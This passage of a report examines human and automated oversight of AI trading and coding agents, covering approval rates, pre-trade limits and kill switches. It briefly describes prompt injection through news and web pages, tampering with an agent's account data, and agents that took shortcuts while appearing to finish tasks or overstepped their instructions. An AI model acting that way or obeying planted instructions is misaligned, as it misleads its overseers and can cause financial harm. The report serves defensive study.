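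### How much a slow stop can cost

There is a simple limit on the damage. If a system can lose at most *r* dollars a minute, and people need *T* minutes to stop it after the first harmful action, then the loss *L* at the moment they stop it satisfies

*L* ≤ *r* × *T*

Knight lost roughly $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute or $170,000 a second. At that rate, earlier stops would have cost:

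| Time to stop | Estimated loss | Share of the actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $1.7 million | 0.4% |
| 1 minute | $10 million | 2% |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | 11% |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | 100% |

These figures assume a constant rate of loss, which is unlikely. The failed repair spread the problem to more servers, so losses probably built up faster later on. If so, an early stop would have cost less than the table suggests. If losses were instead heaviest at the start, it would have cost more. A guaranteed upper limit has to be based on the highest rate the system can reach, which can be far above the average. The program in the Flash Crash, for example, more than doubled its speed partway through.

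The formula also leaves out what happens after the stop. Stopping Knight's orders kept its unwanted positions from growing, but the firm still had to get rid of them at whatever prices it could find. Applying the limit to the positions themselves is therefore safer. Knight's came to about $6.65 billion, or $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. The account where they first appeared had a $2 million limit, which Knight hadn't connected to any automatic control. At the average rate, the position would have passed that limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce it.

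People were much too slow to keep Knight within its limit, but someone who disconnected the system after five minutes would still have avoided nearly nine-tenths of the loss, if the loss grew at a roughly constant rate.

A firm can also use the formula in reverse. If it can bear a loss of *B*, *T* must be no more than *B* divided by *r*. A firm that can bear a loss of $20 million has about two minutes if it loses money at Knight's average rate, and nearly six at Citigroup's rate of about $3.5 million a minute. The firm can then run a drill to see whether its staff can find and stop a fault in that time.

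### How carefully do people review an agent's requests?

Requiring approval beforehand avoids this race, since a slow decision then delays trades without causing wrong ones. It depends on the person paying attention, though, and the Citigroup trader approved the mistaken order twice.

Psychologists have long studied two reasons why attention fails. One is limited vigilance, as people watching for something rare tend to miss more of it the longer they watch. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and search less hard for evidence against it. At a 2025 seminar on human oversight, two speakers argued that many supposedly new problems of supervising AI are familiar from this research. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, also lists workload, motivation and training as factors that affect an overseer.

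Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. This figure alone doesn't prove much, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment from a research firm, which hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

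Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Vigilance research would predict the decline over a session, but the decline might be partly due to testers who reached 50 requests having clicked faster from the start. Even so, the true figure for ordinary users could be several times higher than 13.6% and still be poor.

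Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode themselves and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

Many requests never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had told the agent to go ahead without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some cases involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover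 only failures, they can't show how often approval fails. The uninformative requests resemble the warnings in the Citigroup case, where most of the 711 concerned individual orders and the one about the total gave no figure.

Reviewers who make an effort can still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on coding tasks in which some defects were silent, meaning nothing visibly broke. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their success at finding defects varied considerably from task to task, but their confidence stayed the same. It may help explain this that some developers treat passing a test as a guarantee that the code is correct, as Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

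Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also found supervising agents demanding, even when the agents reduced their overall workload. The paper leaves others to test its hypothesis that developers review less closely as requests pile up, and Anthropic's experiment offers some support for it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on fatigue, time and trust as well as risk.

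All of this evidence comes from software work, where an agent that asks for permission can usually wait for an answer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on misleading websites, reduced time pressure even further by having participants supervise a recording. They let it play to approve the agent's actions or skipped to object. A market keeps moving while the reviewer thinks, so these studies may well overestimate how well people would supervise trades.

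### Arguments that go further than the data

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that human oversight of AI in fast markets is fragile and often illusory. It proposes automatic safeguards that would pass only ambiguous cases to people. The abstract states as a finding that such safeguards reduce high-speed risks better than people do, but it describes no experiment. It cites earlier research on human attention and incidents such as Knight and the Flash Crash as support.

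Those cases only partly support the argument. The five-second pause in 2010 did what no person could have done in the time. But Knight's staff had 45 minutes and mostly lacked instructions, so their failure is weak evidence of what a prepared team could achieve. Automatic safeguards also depend on people to maintain them. One of Citigroup's checks was supposed to suspend sales of a share whose price moved too far. The bank had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The FCA concluded that the old limit would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

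*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers give agents standard tasks and then examine the results and logs. Some agents seemed to have completed a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, which became clear only on closer review. These are observed cases, but they come from a single laboratory.

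Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people get complacent. This is plausible and fits the research on vigilance, but their fieldwork didn't test it, since the laboratory's researchers didn't watch the agents continuously. If Passi and Singh are right, then as agents improve, there will be fewer mistakes to catch, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

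### Where review works

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan is a single question about the whole task, and the user usually has an opinion on the answer. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than mistakes, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Review also works better when the action is slow. Citigroup's trading program was instructed to spread its sales over the day, and further checks suspended many of the orders. So in the nearly 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the program was sold. The trader responded no faster than one might expect of somebody who didn't know there was a problem, but that was soon enough because most of the order was still waiting.

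A third helpful condition is that the person can undo the action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company lets its coding agent edit files within a project without asking first because developers can inspect those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints for other kinds of action too, so that developers don't have to catch every problem in advance. This approach is less helpful for completed trades.

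When these conditions hold, human involvement can make the work better as well as safer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents performed better together, although with simulated users the collaboration took more steps.

People can also save their attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated checker handle all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when the agent reviews a colleague's work. This is one customer's account on a vendor's website, but Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier test, its checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the company conceded that someone who already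 reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off relying on it.

For the invented fund whose agent wants to sell £20 million of shares, this suggests that the approval request should show the manager the total, the reason for the sale and the fund's holdings afterwards. To check whether she reads what she approves, the firm could occasionally add a fake £200 million proposal to the genuine ones, with the connection to the broker switched off. This would be one way to follow Langer and colleagues' suggestion of measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs.

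## Can limits set in advance do the refusing?

A person who can't review every action can still decide beforehand which actions to allow. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this "anticipatory" oversight, in contrast to reactive oversight, in which someone watches the agent and steps in. They argue that reactive oversight works poorly when an agent handles dozens of items an hour, because approving each item defeats the purpose of having an agent, and checking overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened.

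### Rules first, inspection afterwards

In anticipatory oversight, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" for the agent, with four kinds of content. For the invented £500 million fund, it might include:

- **Purposes.** Keep the fund at 60% shares and 40% bonds, and trade cheaply.
- **Boundaries.** Trade only securities on an approved list, through two named brokers, and never borrow.
- **Considerations.** Where no rule settles a case, be fair both to clients who are leaving the fund and to those who are staying.
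- **Escalation triggers.** Hand the decision to the manager if price data is more than a minute old.

In the specification phase, the manager writes the agenda and can test a draft in a simulation before using it. At runtime, the agent acts within the agenda, and a trigger can bring the manager back in. In the inspection phase, she reviews what the agent did across many actions, compares it with what she wanted, and revises the agenda for the next round. The manager still oversees the agent reactively, but the agenda sets in advance when the agent must call her in.

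Baum and colleagues present this as a way to meet the tracking condition of meaningful human control. Some of the reasons a system should respond to concern a single action, such as a reason to brake now. Others are "distal", meaning they come from long-range plans, values and the commitments of a role. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

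Their main example is an agent that answers mail for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head considers supervising them central to her job. A trading agent could drift in a similar way. Suppose it always sells whichever shares are easiest to sell. Every sale gets a good price, but after a year the fund holds mostly shares that are hard to sell, which is dangerous if many clients want their money back at once. The manager would see this only by looking at the whole year, and could then set a minimum for easily sold shares.

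Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which the process can fail. Specification fails if the manager never thought of that minimum. Translation fails if she wrote it down but the software turned it into a rule about cash alone. Compliance fails if the software holds the correct rule but doesn't make the agent follow it. Inspection fails if nobody compares the trades with the agenda, or if the logs are too unwieldy for anyone to do so. The distinction is useful because each failure has a different remedy and often a different person to answer for it.

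A firm could also write an impressive agenda, hold monthly inspections and change nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk of an illusion of control and concede that their scheme does not prevent it. They argue that the scheme makes the illusion easier to detect, because a real agenda contains reasons as well as boxes to tick, a real inspection looks at conduct over time, and the person in charge must answer for harm even if the paperwork was in order. A trading firm can test for the illusion more directly. If the agenda controls the agent, changing the agenda should change what the agent does, so the manager can lower a limit in a test environment and see whether the system rejects the next order above it.

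The account is philosophical and reports no trial. It covers one person supervising agents in a well-defined setting. It leaves out agents that negotiate with each other, several people who share oversight, and organisations that act as principals. Baum and colleagues think control could extend to several principals but responsibility is harder to extend. Most financial firms would need that extension. Baum and colleagues also argue that a deployer of high-risk agents should postpone deployment unless it can express its reasons in the agenda, inspect conduct against it and update it promptly. In their view, current systems probably fall short.

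That conclusion seems too strict for the numerical parts of an agenda. Software can check an order against a numerical limit, though it can't easily enforce fairness to clients.

### What a limit can refuse

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on agents that trade contracts on the outcomes of future events, describes a set of limits enforced by software that checks every order before submission. The software caps the value of a single trade, the total value of open positions and the amount at stake on any one event. It closes a position that has lost more than a fixed fraction of its cost. It also blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak. With a 10% threshold, for example, an account that peaked at £10 million could not be used to open new positions once it fell below £9 million. The software also rejects orders based on stale information and orders for contracts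 that aren't on an approved list.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, adds limits on concentration, such as a maximum of 10% of the portfolio in any one share, and limits on value at risk. Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. The estimate usually relies on past prices, so it can be least reliable when markets behave unusually.

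A limit on message rate protects against a different fault, a program stuck in a loop. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to measure what such controls prevent and what drawbacks they have. One of its controls rejects new orders from an account that has recently cancelled more than 90% of the orders it placed, provided it has placed at least 20. The control never blocks cancellations, which is sensible because blocking them could leave an agent, or the person stopping it, unable to withdraw orders.

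Unlike numerical limits, approved lists block anything that nobody has considered. The fund's list of brokers would stop the agent from sending money to a new firm, however small the amount. A list of tools limits the agent's abilities in the same way, so an agent without a tool for borrowing can't borrow, whatever it concludes about the benefits.

### Hard and soft blocks

Hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order. The soft blocks were only warnings, and the trader dismissed them with one click.

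Soft blocks are weaker still if the agent receives the warning and can confirm the order itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, found this arrangement at tastytrade, a US broker that lets AI agents trade options. The agent must request a trial run of the order, then submit the token it receives with the real order within 60 seconds. This confirms that the agent's two requests match, but nobody else has approved the order. A soft block is more useful if the warning goes to a person and the order waits for their answer.

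Hard blocks sometimes reject good orders, so a firm needs a way to change them. It could require two people to agree to any increase in a limit and give each temporary increase an end date. Citigroup's wider price limit, introduced for the pandemic, was still in force two years later.

### Why the check must be outside the agent

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, but a language model may not follow them. The news and web pages it reads arrive in the same stream of text as those instructions, so an attacker can plant new instructions in that material.

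Nandi and colleagues compared an instruction with an external check as ways to prevent "self-matches", in which an agent trades with itself and can give a false impression of demand. They asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to offer to buy and sell at the same time. Without a check or a reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and an external check that rejected such orders reduced it to zero. Haiku rarely traded with itself. The reminder had no detectable benefit for Haiku and reduced its completed two-sided trading by about a fifth.

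The check blocks every self-match, so the zero was guaranteed and doesn't show that Sonnet had learned to avoid them. The check rejected 16 such attempts. The manager inspecting her agent should therefore read the rejected orders as well as the completed ones.

Together with the other limits, the check also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. In this experiment, a fairly blunt rule against placing orders at three or more prices on the same side restricted trading more than the cap on total size, which limited how much the agent could have at stake. Most of the 89 rejections came from the rule, and only 9 came from the cap.

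Some designs use another language model as the check. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues against this because the second model's answers also vary, and it proposes a program that rejects any order it can't prove to be within the limits. The paper is promoting its own system, but its argument is sound for numerical limits, because comparing £200 million with £20 million needs no judgement. Some prototypes use a language model earlier, to translate a written policy into rules, and *Agentic Trading* warns that this brings unpredictability into a layer that should have none. A firm could reduce the problem by having a person review the translated rules and then locking them until someone approves a change.

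The agent must also be unable to change the check or bypass it. If the agent can edit the file that contains the limits, or has the password to a second brokerage account, the limits work only if it cooperates. The check therefore needs its own credentials and has to be on the only route to the market. A broker is well placed to run it, and US law already requires brokers to control certain pre-trade limits themselves.

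The check also needs independent data. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment called TradeTrap, in which researchers tampered with the information a trading agent received about its own account. A return of 0.91% became a loss of 61%, and the agent's position utilisation, roughly the share of its capital in use, rose from 21% to 647%. A check that relied on the same false figures might have approved every order. The fund's check should take its positions from the broker's records and refuse any order for which it can't get a valid price.

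### Choosing the numbers

The fund can work out its limits from the loss it can bear and the time its staff need. Suppose it will accept a loss of at most £200,000 from a single fault, which is 0.04% of its value. In drills, staff took ten minutes to stop the agent after its first wrong order, and the firm doubles this to allow for a bad day. Rearranging the bound from the previous section gives a permitted loss rate of

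*r* = *B* / *T* = £200,000 / 20 minutes = £10,000 a minute

A pre-trade check can't see a future loss, though. It sees the value of an order. The firm therefore needs an estimate, *k*, of how much it loses for each pound of shares that it sells by mistake and has to buy back. If it cautiously assumes that the price rises by 2% in the meantime, then *k* is 0.02 and

permitted selling rate = *r* / *k* = £500,000 a minute

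absolute cap = *B* / *k* = £10 million

The agent may then sell up to £10 million on its own. For the £20 million sale it has to ask the manager, whose approval raises the cap to £20 million for that sale only. The sale takes 40 minutes at the permitted rate, which is acceptable for a rebalancing.

In the earlier example of the frozen data feed, the check would now reject the first order above £20 million even if nobody had noticed the fault. The fund's old limit on its total position would have let through £80 million of mistaken sales.

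The rate limit is for mistakes that the cap doesn't catch. If the manager approved the sale of the wrong shares, the cap would allow all £20 million. At £500,000 a minute, she would have 20 minutes to notice and stop the sale before the estimated loss reached £200,000.

These results depend on the 2% figure. If the shares rose by 5% before the fund bought them back, £10 million of mistaken sales would cost £500,000. The firm should therefore base *k* on bad days in the market and add a separate limit that halts the agent when its measured loss reaches a set amount.

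### When permitted orders add up

A limit on the size of each order isn't enough, because the broker's software could split a mistaken £200 million sale into orders small enough to pass.

Nandi and colleagues show this in their simulator. A check on individual orders rejects one order for 60 lots (a lot is the market's standard trading unit) but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price. Their cap on the total closes this gap by adding each proposed order, at its full size, to the orders still waiting on the same side. Otherwise, an agent could send hundreds of orders before the first one traded.

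The fund's total limit needs to cover every account, broker and agent that trades for it, since two agents with a cap of £10 million each can sell £20 million between them. It also needs to cover more than one time period, because a limit of £10 million a day permits £50 million over a working week, a tenth of the fund. The firm should limit total trading as well as the net position, because an agent that repeatedly sells and buys back the same shares ends each day with the same position but pays trading costs every time.

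Borrowing can create a similar problem. Imagine a different agent, with £10 million in cash and permission to borrow up to half the value of any shares it buys. It buys £10 million of shares, borrows £5 million against them, buys more shares, borrows £2.5 million against those, and so on. Each loan follows the rule. If it can borrow a fraction *h* of the value each time, its holdings approach

£10 million / (1 − *h*)

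With *h* at one half, the total is £20 million, twice the original cash. US rules generally allow an investor no more than that multiple when first buying shares with borrowed money. If a lender accepted an *h* of 80%, the total would approach £50 million, and a 10% fall in the shares would wipe out half of the original cash. A limit on total holdings would stop the agent at the level the firm intended.

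With options, even the total size of the orders can be a poor guide to risk. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price and obliges its seller to honor that right. In an example from Wang and Saxena, a trader sells one option and buys another as protection, so the pair can lose at most $400. If an agent leaves out the protective option, the possible loss rises to $9,900, even though the order has fewer parts and may look smaller. A check for options therefore has to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position. Some brokers avoid the worst cases with a simpler rule. Alpaca, for example, rejects options sold without cover at every account level.

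Cumulative limits restrict harm but may not prevent it. Nandi and colleagues also used a program to search for profitable ways to mislead the simulated market with orders meant to be cancelled. A cap on total orders reduced the best gains it found by roughly 40%, and the remaining gains came from orders within the limits.

### Actions that need approval

Some actions are too consequential to leave to a rule, or too unusual for anyone to have written one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make the decision at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's consequential actions may be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason to require human approval beforehand.

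For the fund, this could mean the manager approves sales above £10 million, the first trade with any new broker and every transfer of cash out of the fund. The external check should decide whether an action needs approval, because a planted instruction could cause the agent to treat a new account as familiar. The threshold has to be cumulative, or the agent could sell £9 million twice without approval. If the manager doesn't respond, the order should wait or expire.

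The Singapore document suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable, but a year of good conduct in calm markets is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a crash, and an old version's record doesn't show that a new version of the model is reliable. Keeping approval requests rare should also help, since Claude Code users rejected whole plans much more often than individual requests.

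### What existing designs include

Wang and Saxena, who also examined options agents, provide the most detailed evidence on academic designs in their review *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). They began with 127 papers and selected 15 trading schemes described in enough detail to assess. Two experts rated each published design on nine measures, using fixed criteria. Four measures covered performance under market stress, such as reacting quickly to a shock and containing losses. The other five covered security against threats such as false news and tampering with the agent's memory.

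No scheme earned full credit on any of the four stress measures. Twelve received no credit for rapid reaction, and no paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper described a scheme that both tracked where news came from and required a second source before acting on it.

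None of the seven schemes with published code enforced a stop-loss (a rule that closes a losing position) or a position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code included neither.

These results are weak evidence about the systems that trading firms use. A low rating means that the paper didn't describe a control, which a company using the design could have added. None of the seven code releases could send an order to a broker, so their developers had less reason to include limits on orders. But anyone who connects such a prototype to a real account has to build the missing controls, and TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub.

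Products that can trade do somewhat better. The options study by Wang and Saxena covered 26 systems, including all eight broker-offered agent interfaces they found. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model before the order went out, and 4 calculated and enforced a maximum loss. Seventeen of the 26 could trade without a mandatory human step. The ratings rely on public documents and code, so an undocumented control counts as missing. Wang and Saxena also chose nine of the systems for variety, so the totals are a poor estimate for the whole market.

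Anyone who adds a loss limit has to decide what happens when the agent reaches it. In a simulation included in the academic review, hundreds of agents held the same share. Halting an agent was much safer than automatically selling its position, because each round of forced sales pushed the price down and triggered the next.

### Agents that refuse by themselves

An agent can also decline a task or ask for help without any external check. Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design orders that would profit from misleading the market while avoiding their alerts. It declined in all 240 rounds and offered to help detect such orders instead. They tried only one wording of the prompt. Their search program, far simpler than a language model, found orders that met both goals.

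Sometimes an agent notices a problem that no numerical limit would catch. In the academic review, Wang and Saxena showed three models false reports that had moved markets and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. Two of the reports were a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account and a 2023 story about an explosion at the Pentagon. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. The position limit check would have allowed a sale.

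The same model sold everything, every time, when given a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. Google's gemini-3.5-flash sold in 28% of cases when the Associated Press message named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". The model apparently recognised the famous hoax when Obama was named, which it could not do with a new hoax.

A firm can benefit from an agent's caution without relying on it. If the fund's agent declines to trade or refers the order to the manager, the order should wait, even if it is within every limit. The check should still reject any order that exceeds a limit, however confident the agent is.

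## How do emergency stops work, and what can they break?

Limits set in advance catch only the faults that someone anticipated. For other faults, a firm needs a way to stop an agent that is already trading. A kill switch cancels an agent's or a firm's open orders, or cuts off its ability to act. A circuit breaker halts or slows a whole market or service when it crosses a preset threshold. Both prevent further trades but leave the agent holding the shares it has already bought, which causes much of the trouble with emergency stops.

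### Four levels of stop

| What stops | Trigger | Who or what pulls it | Open orders | Positions | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A breached limit, or a person's judgement | The firm's control software or a duty manager | Cancelled | Unchanged | Whoever the firm has named |
| One firm | A lost connection, or signs that its systems are out of control | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Cancelled, sometimes with exceptions | Unchanged | The firm, once whoever cut it off agrees |
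| One share | The price stays at the edge of a band | The exchange where the share is listed, automatically | Mostly kept, but traders can cancel them | Unchanged, and stuck during the pause | The listing exchange, by auction |
| The whole US share market | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | The exchanges, automatically | Visible orders mostly kept, hidden ones cancelled | Unchanged, and stuck during the halt | The exchanges, by auction or on the next trading day |

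To stop a single agent, the control software should block new orders before cancelling existing ones, because an agent that sees its orders disappear may send them again. A cancellation is a message to the exchange and can arrive after the order has traded, so the software has to wait for the exchange's replies before it can work out what the agent owns. Shutting down the language model does not cancel the agent's orders, because they are stored on the exchange's computers.

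Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which deals with part of that problem. The firm's computer and the exchange's send each other short "heartbeat" messages, and if the firm's messages stop arriving, the exchange cancels the firm's orders. Some exchanges exempt orders meant to last several days. But if an agent crashes while its broker's computers keep running, the exchange still receives heartbeats and leaves the agent's orders in place. To detect such a crash, the broker needs a separate heartbeat from the agent.

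A firm shouldn't rely only on a lost connection to trigger an emergency stop, because a faulty program can stay connected and keep trading, as Knight Capital's did. A 2017 EU regulation therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

In the US, price bands protect individual shares. For large companies, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges don't execute trades outside it. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. It then holds an auction, collecting buy and sell orders and setting one price for all of them.

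NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes the rules for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) from the previous day's close halts trading for at least 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time closes the market until the next trading day. During a halt, traders can cancel orders and submit certain new ones for the reopening auction. On NYSE, a human market maker can run that auction by hand if conditions require it, so a share may reopen a little late.

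### Stopped halfway through a hedge

Another invented agent trades for a firm that profits from small price differences between London shares and futures on the London index. The agent buys shares and sells futures of the same value. The futures are a hedge, so if the whole market falls, the firm gains on them roughly what it loses on the shares.

1. **10:00:00.** The agent starts buying £10 million of shares.
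2. **10:00:40.** It has bought £8 million. Two orders are waiting at the exchanges, one to buy the last £2 million of shares and one to sell £8 million of futures.
3. **10:00:41.** The control software counts far too many messages from the agent and triggers the kill switch.
4. **10:00:42.** The switch cancels both orders and blocks the agent.

The firm now owns £8 million of shares without a hedge. Cancelling the purchase was right, but cancelling the futures sale removed the one order that would have made the firm safer. If the market falls 2% before anybody acts, the firm loses £160,000, when with the hedge it would have lost almost nothing.

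The firm could *freeze*, leaving the position alone until it understands the fault. This requires no information and can't make the position larger. If the shares typically move 0.3% in 20 minutes, the firm would typically gain or lose about £24,000 while it waits. Freezing is nearly harmless for the earlier £500 million fund. If a stop interrupts its £20 million sale halfway, the fund holds 62% of its money in shares instead of 60%, and can finish the sale later that day.

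Alternatively, a separate and much simpler program could *reduce the risk* by selling £8 million of futures, which would cost £1,600 at a rate of 0.02%. But suppose the fault was a data feed that counted every purchase four times, and the firm really owns £2 million of shares. The program would then sell £6 million of futures too many, and a 2% rise in the market would cost the firm £120,000. The program should therefore take the position from the broker's records and never sell more than needed to bring the firm's exposure to zero. Selling the shares themselves would be riskier, because it would push a falling market down further.

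*Handing over to a person* is the only option that can lead to an explanation of what went wrong, but it takes time, and the position is still frozen until she is ready. She needs to see what the agent had planned, what it completed and which orders the switch cancelled. She also needs a way to trade that still works if the switch disables the whole desk, which is easy to overlook.

For this agent, the best arrangement is probably for the switch to cancel any order that would enlarge the position, and for a separate program to complete the hedge if the broker's figures confirm the position. The manager would then take over. If the figures don't match, the firm would freeze trading. This works when somebody can classify each order beforehand as adding to risk or reducing it, which is simple for shares and one future but much harder for a portfolio of options.

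Changing how the agent trades would be better still. If it bought £500,000 of shares, hedged them, and only then bought the next £500,000, a stop at any moment would leave at most £500,000 unhedged. A 2% fall would then cost £10,000. The agent would be slower and might miss some opportunities, but the kill switch could stay simple.

### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

A market-wide halt can leave many firms unable to hedge at the same time. US shares, options and index futures all stop trading together, so a firm that has bought but not hedged has to wait at least 15 minutes. Traders who expect a halt will want to finish trading before it begins. If enough of them sell early, they push the market towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

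In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a stock market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker, so any difference must come from the breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. An early draft of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that the breaker tends to lower share prices and make them more volatile. In the published version, volatility rises sharply as the market approaches the threshold for a halt, trading increases, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. The effect on welfare is mixed in the model, where a halt hurts investors who trade to share risk but can help by interrupting speculation.

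Even a modest rise in volatility can matter a lot near a threshold. Suppose the index is 1% above the level that triggers a halt. If its movements are random, with no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it touches that level within the next hour is

*P* = 2 × Φ(−*d* / *σ*)

where *d* is the distance to the threshold, *σ* is the volatility over the hour, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a volatility of 0.5%, *P* is about 4.6%. If nervous traders raise the volatility to 0.75%, *P* is about 18%, roughly four times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threshold could help to bring about its own halt.

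In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the scheme's fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit-breaker threshold.

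The American thresholds are further apart, which may make a difference. In China, traders knew after the first pause that a further fall of two percentage points would end the day's trading. In the US, the next threshold is six points away and triggers only another 15-minute pause.

The best American evidence comes from March 2020, when the pandemic triggered four Level 1 halts, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. They were the first under the current thresholds, which date from 2012. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the rules permanent, reviews a study of those days by exchanges and industry advisers. After each halt the index fell further, to lows of 8.01%, 9.58%, 12.18% and 9.83% below the previous close.

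The industry study concluded that the thresholds had no magnet effect, because prices settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. But a magnet effect concerns trading before a halt, so a further fall afterwards is little evidence either way. Two near misses are more informative. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold. A very strong magnet effect would probably have pushed it across a threshold on at least one of these occasions. But two near misses can't rule out the moderate increase in volatility that Chen and colleagues describe.

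It is also unclear whether the halts calmed the market. The industry study concluded that they did, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, one of them a second after the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. US share prices also usually become steadier as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. For some groups of shares, volatility appeared to rise after trading resumed.

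The SEC was more confident that the halts did no apparent harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and all reopened within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. The reopening and opening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January 2020, which suggests that buyers and sellers came back. A halt can give people time to assess news, but according to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock.

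If price thresholds attract traders, basing halts on volatility instead might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that this weakens the magnet effect in a model, but its summary includes no exchange data to support the proposal. Traders would also find such halts harder to predict, which might prevent a rush but would make hedges harder to plan.

### Slower markets

An exchange can halt a fast market, or it can make the market itself slower. Most exchanges today process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so being first by a millionth of a second is valuable.

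In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared two products that follow the S&P 500, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded near New York. When one price moves first, a fast trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Greater speed made competing more expensive but hardly changed the average profit from each opportunity.

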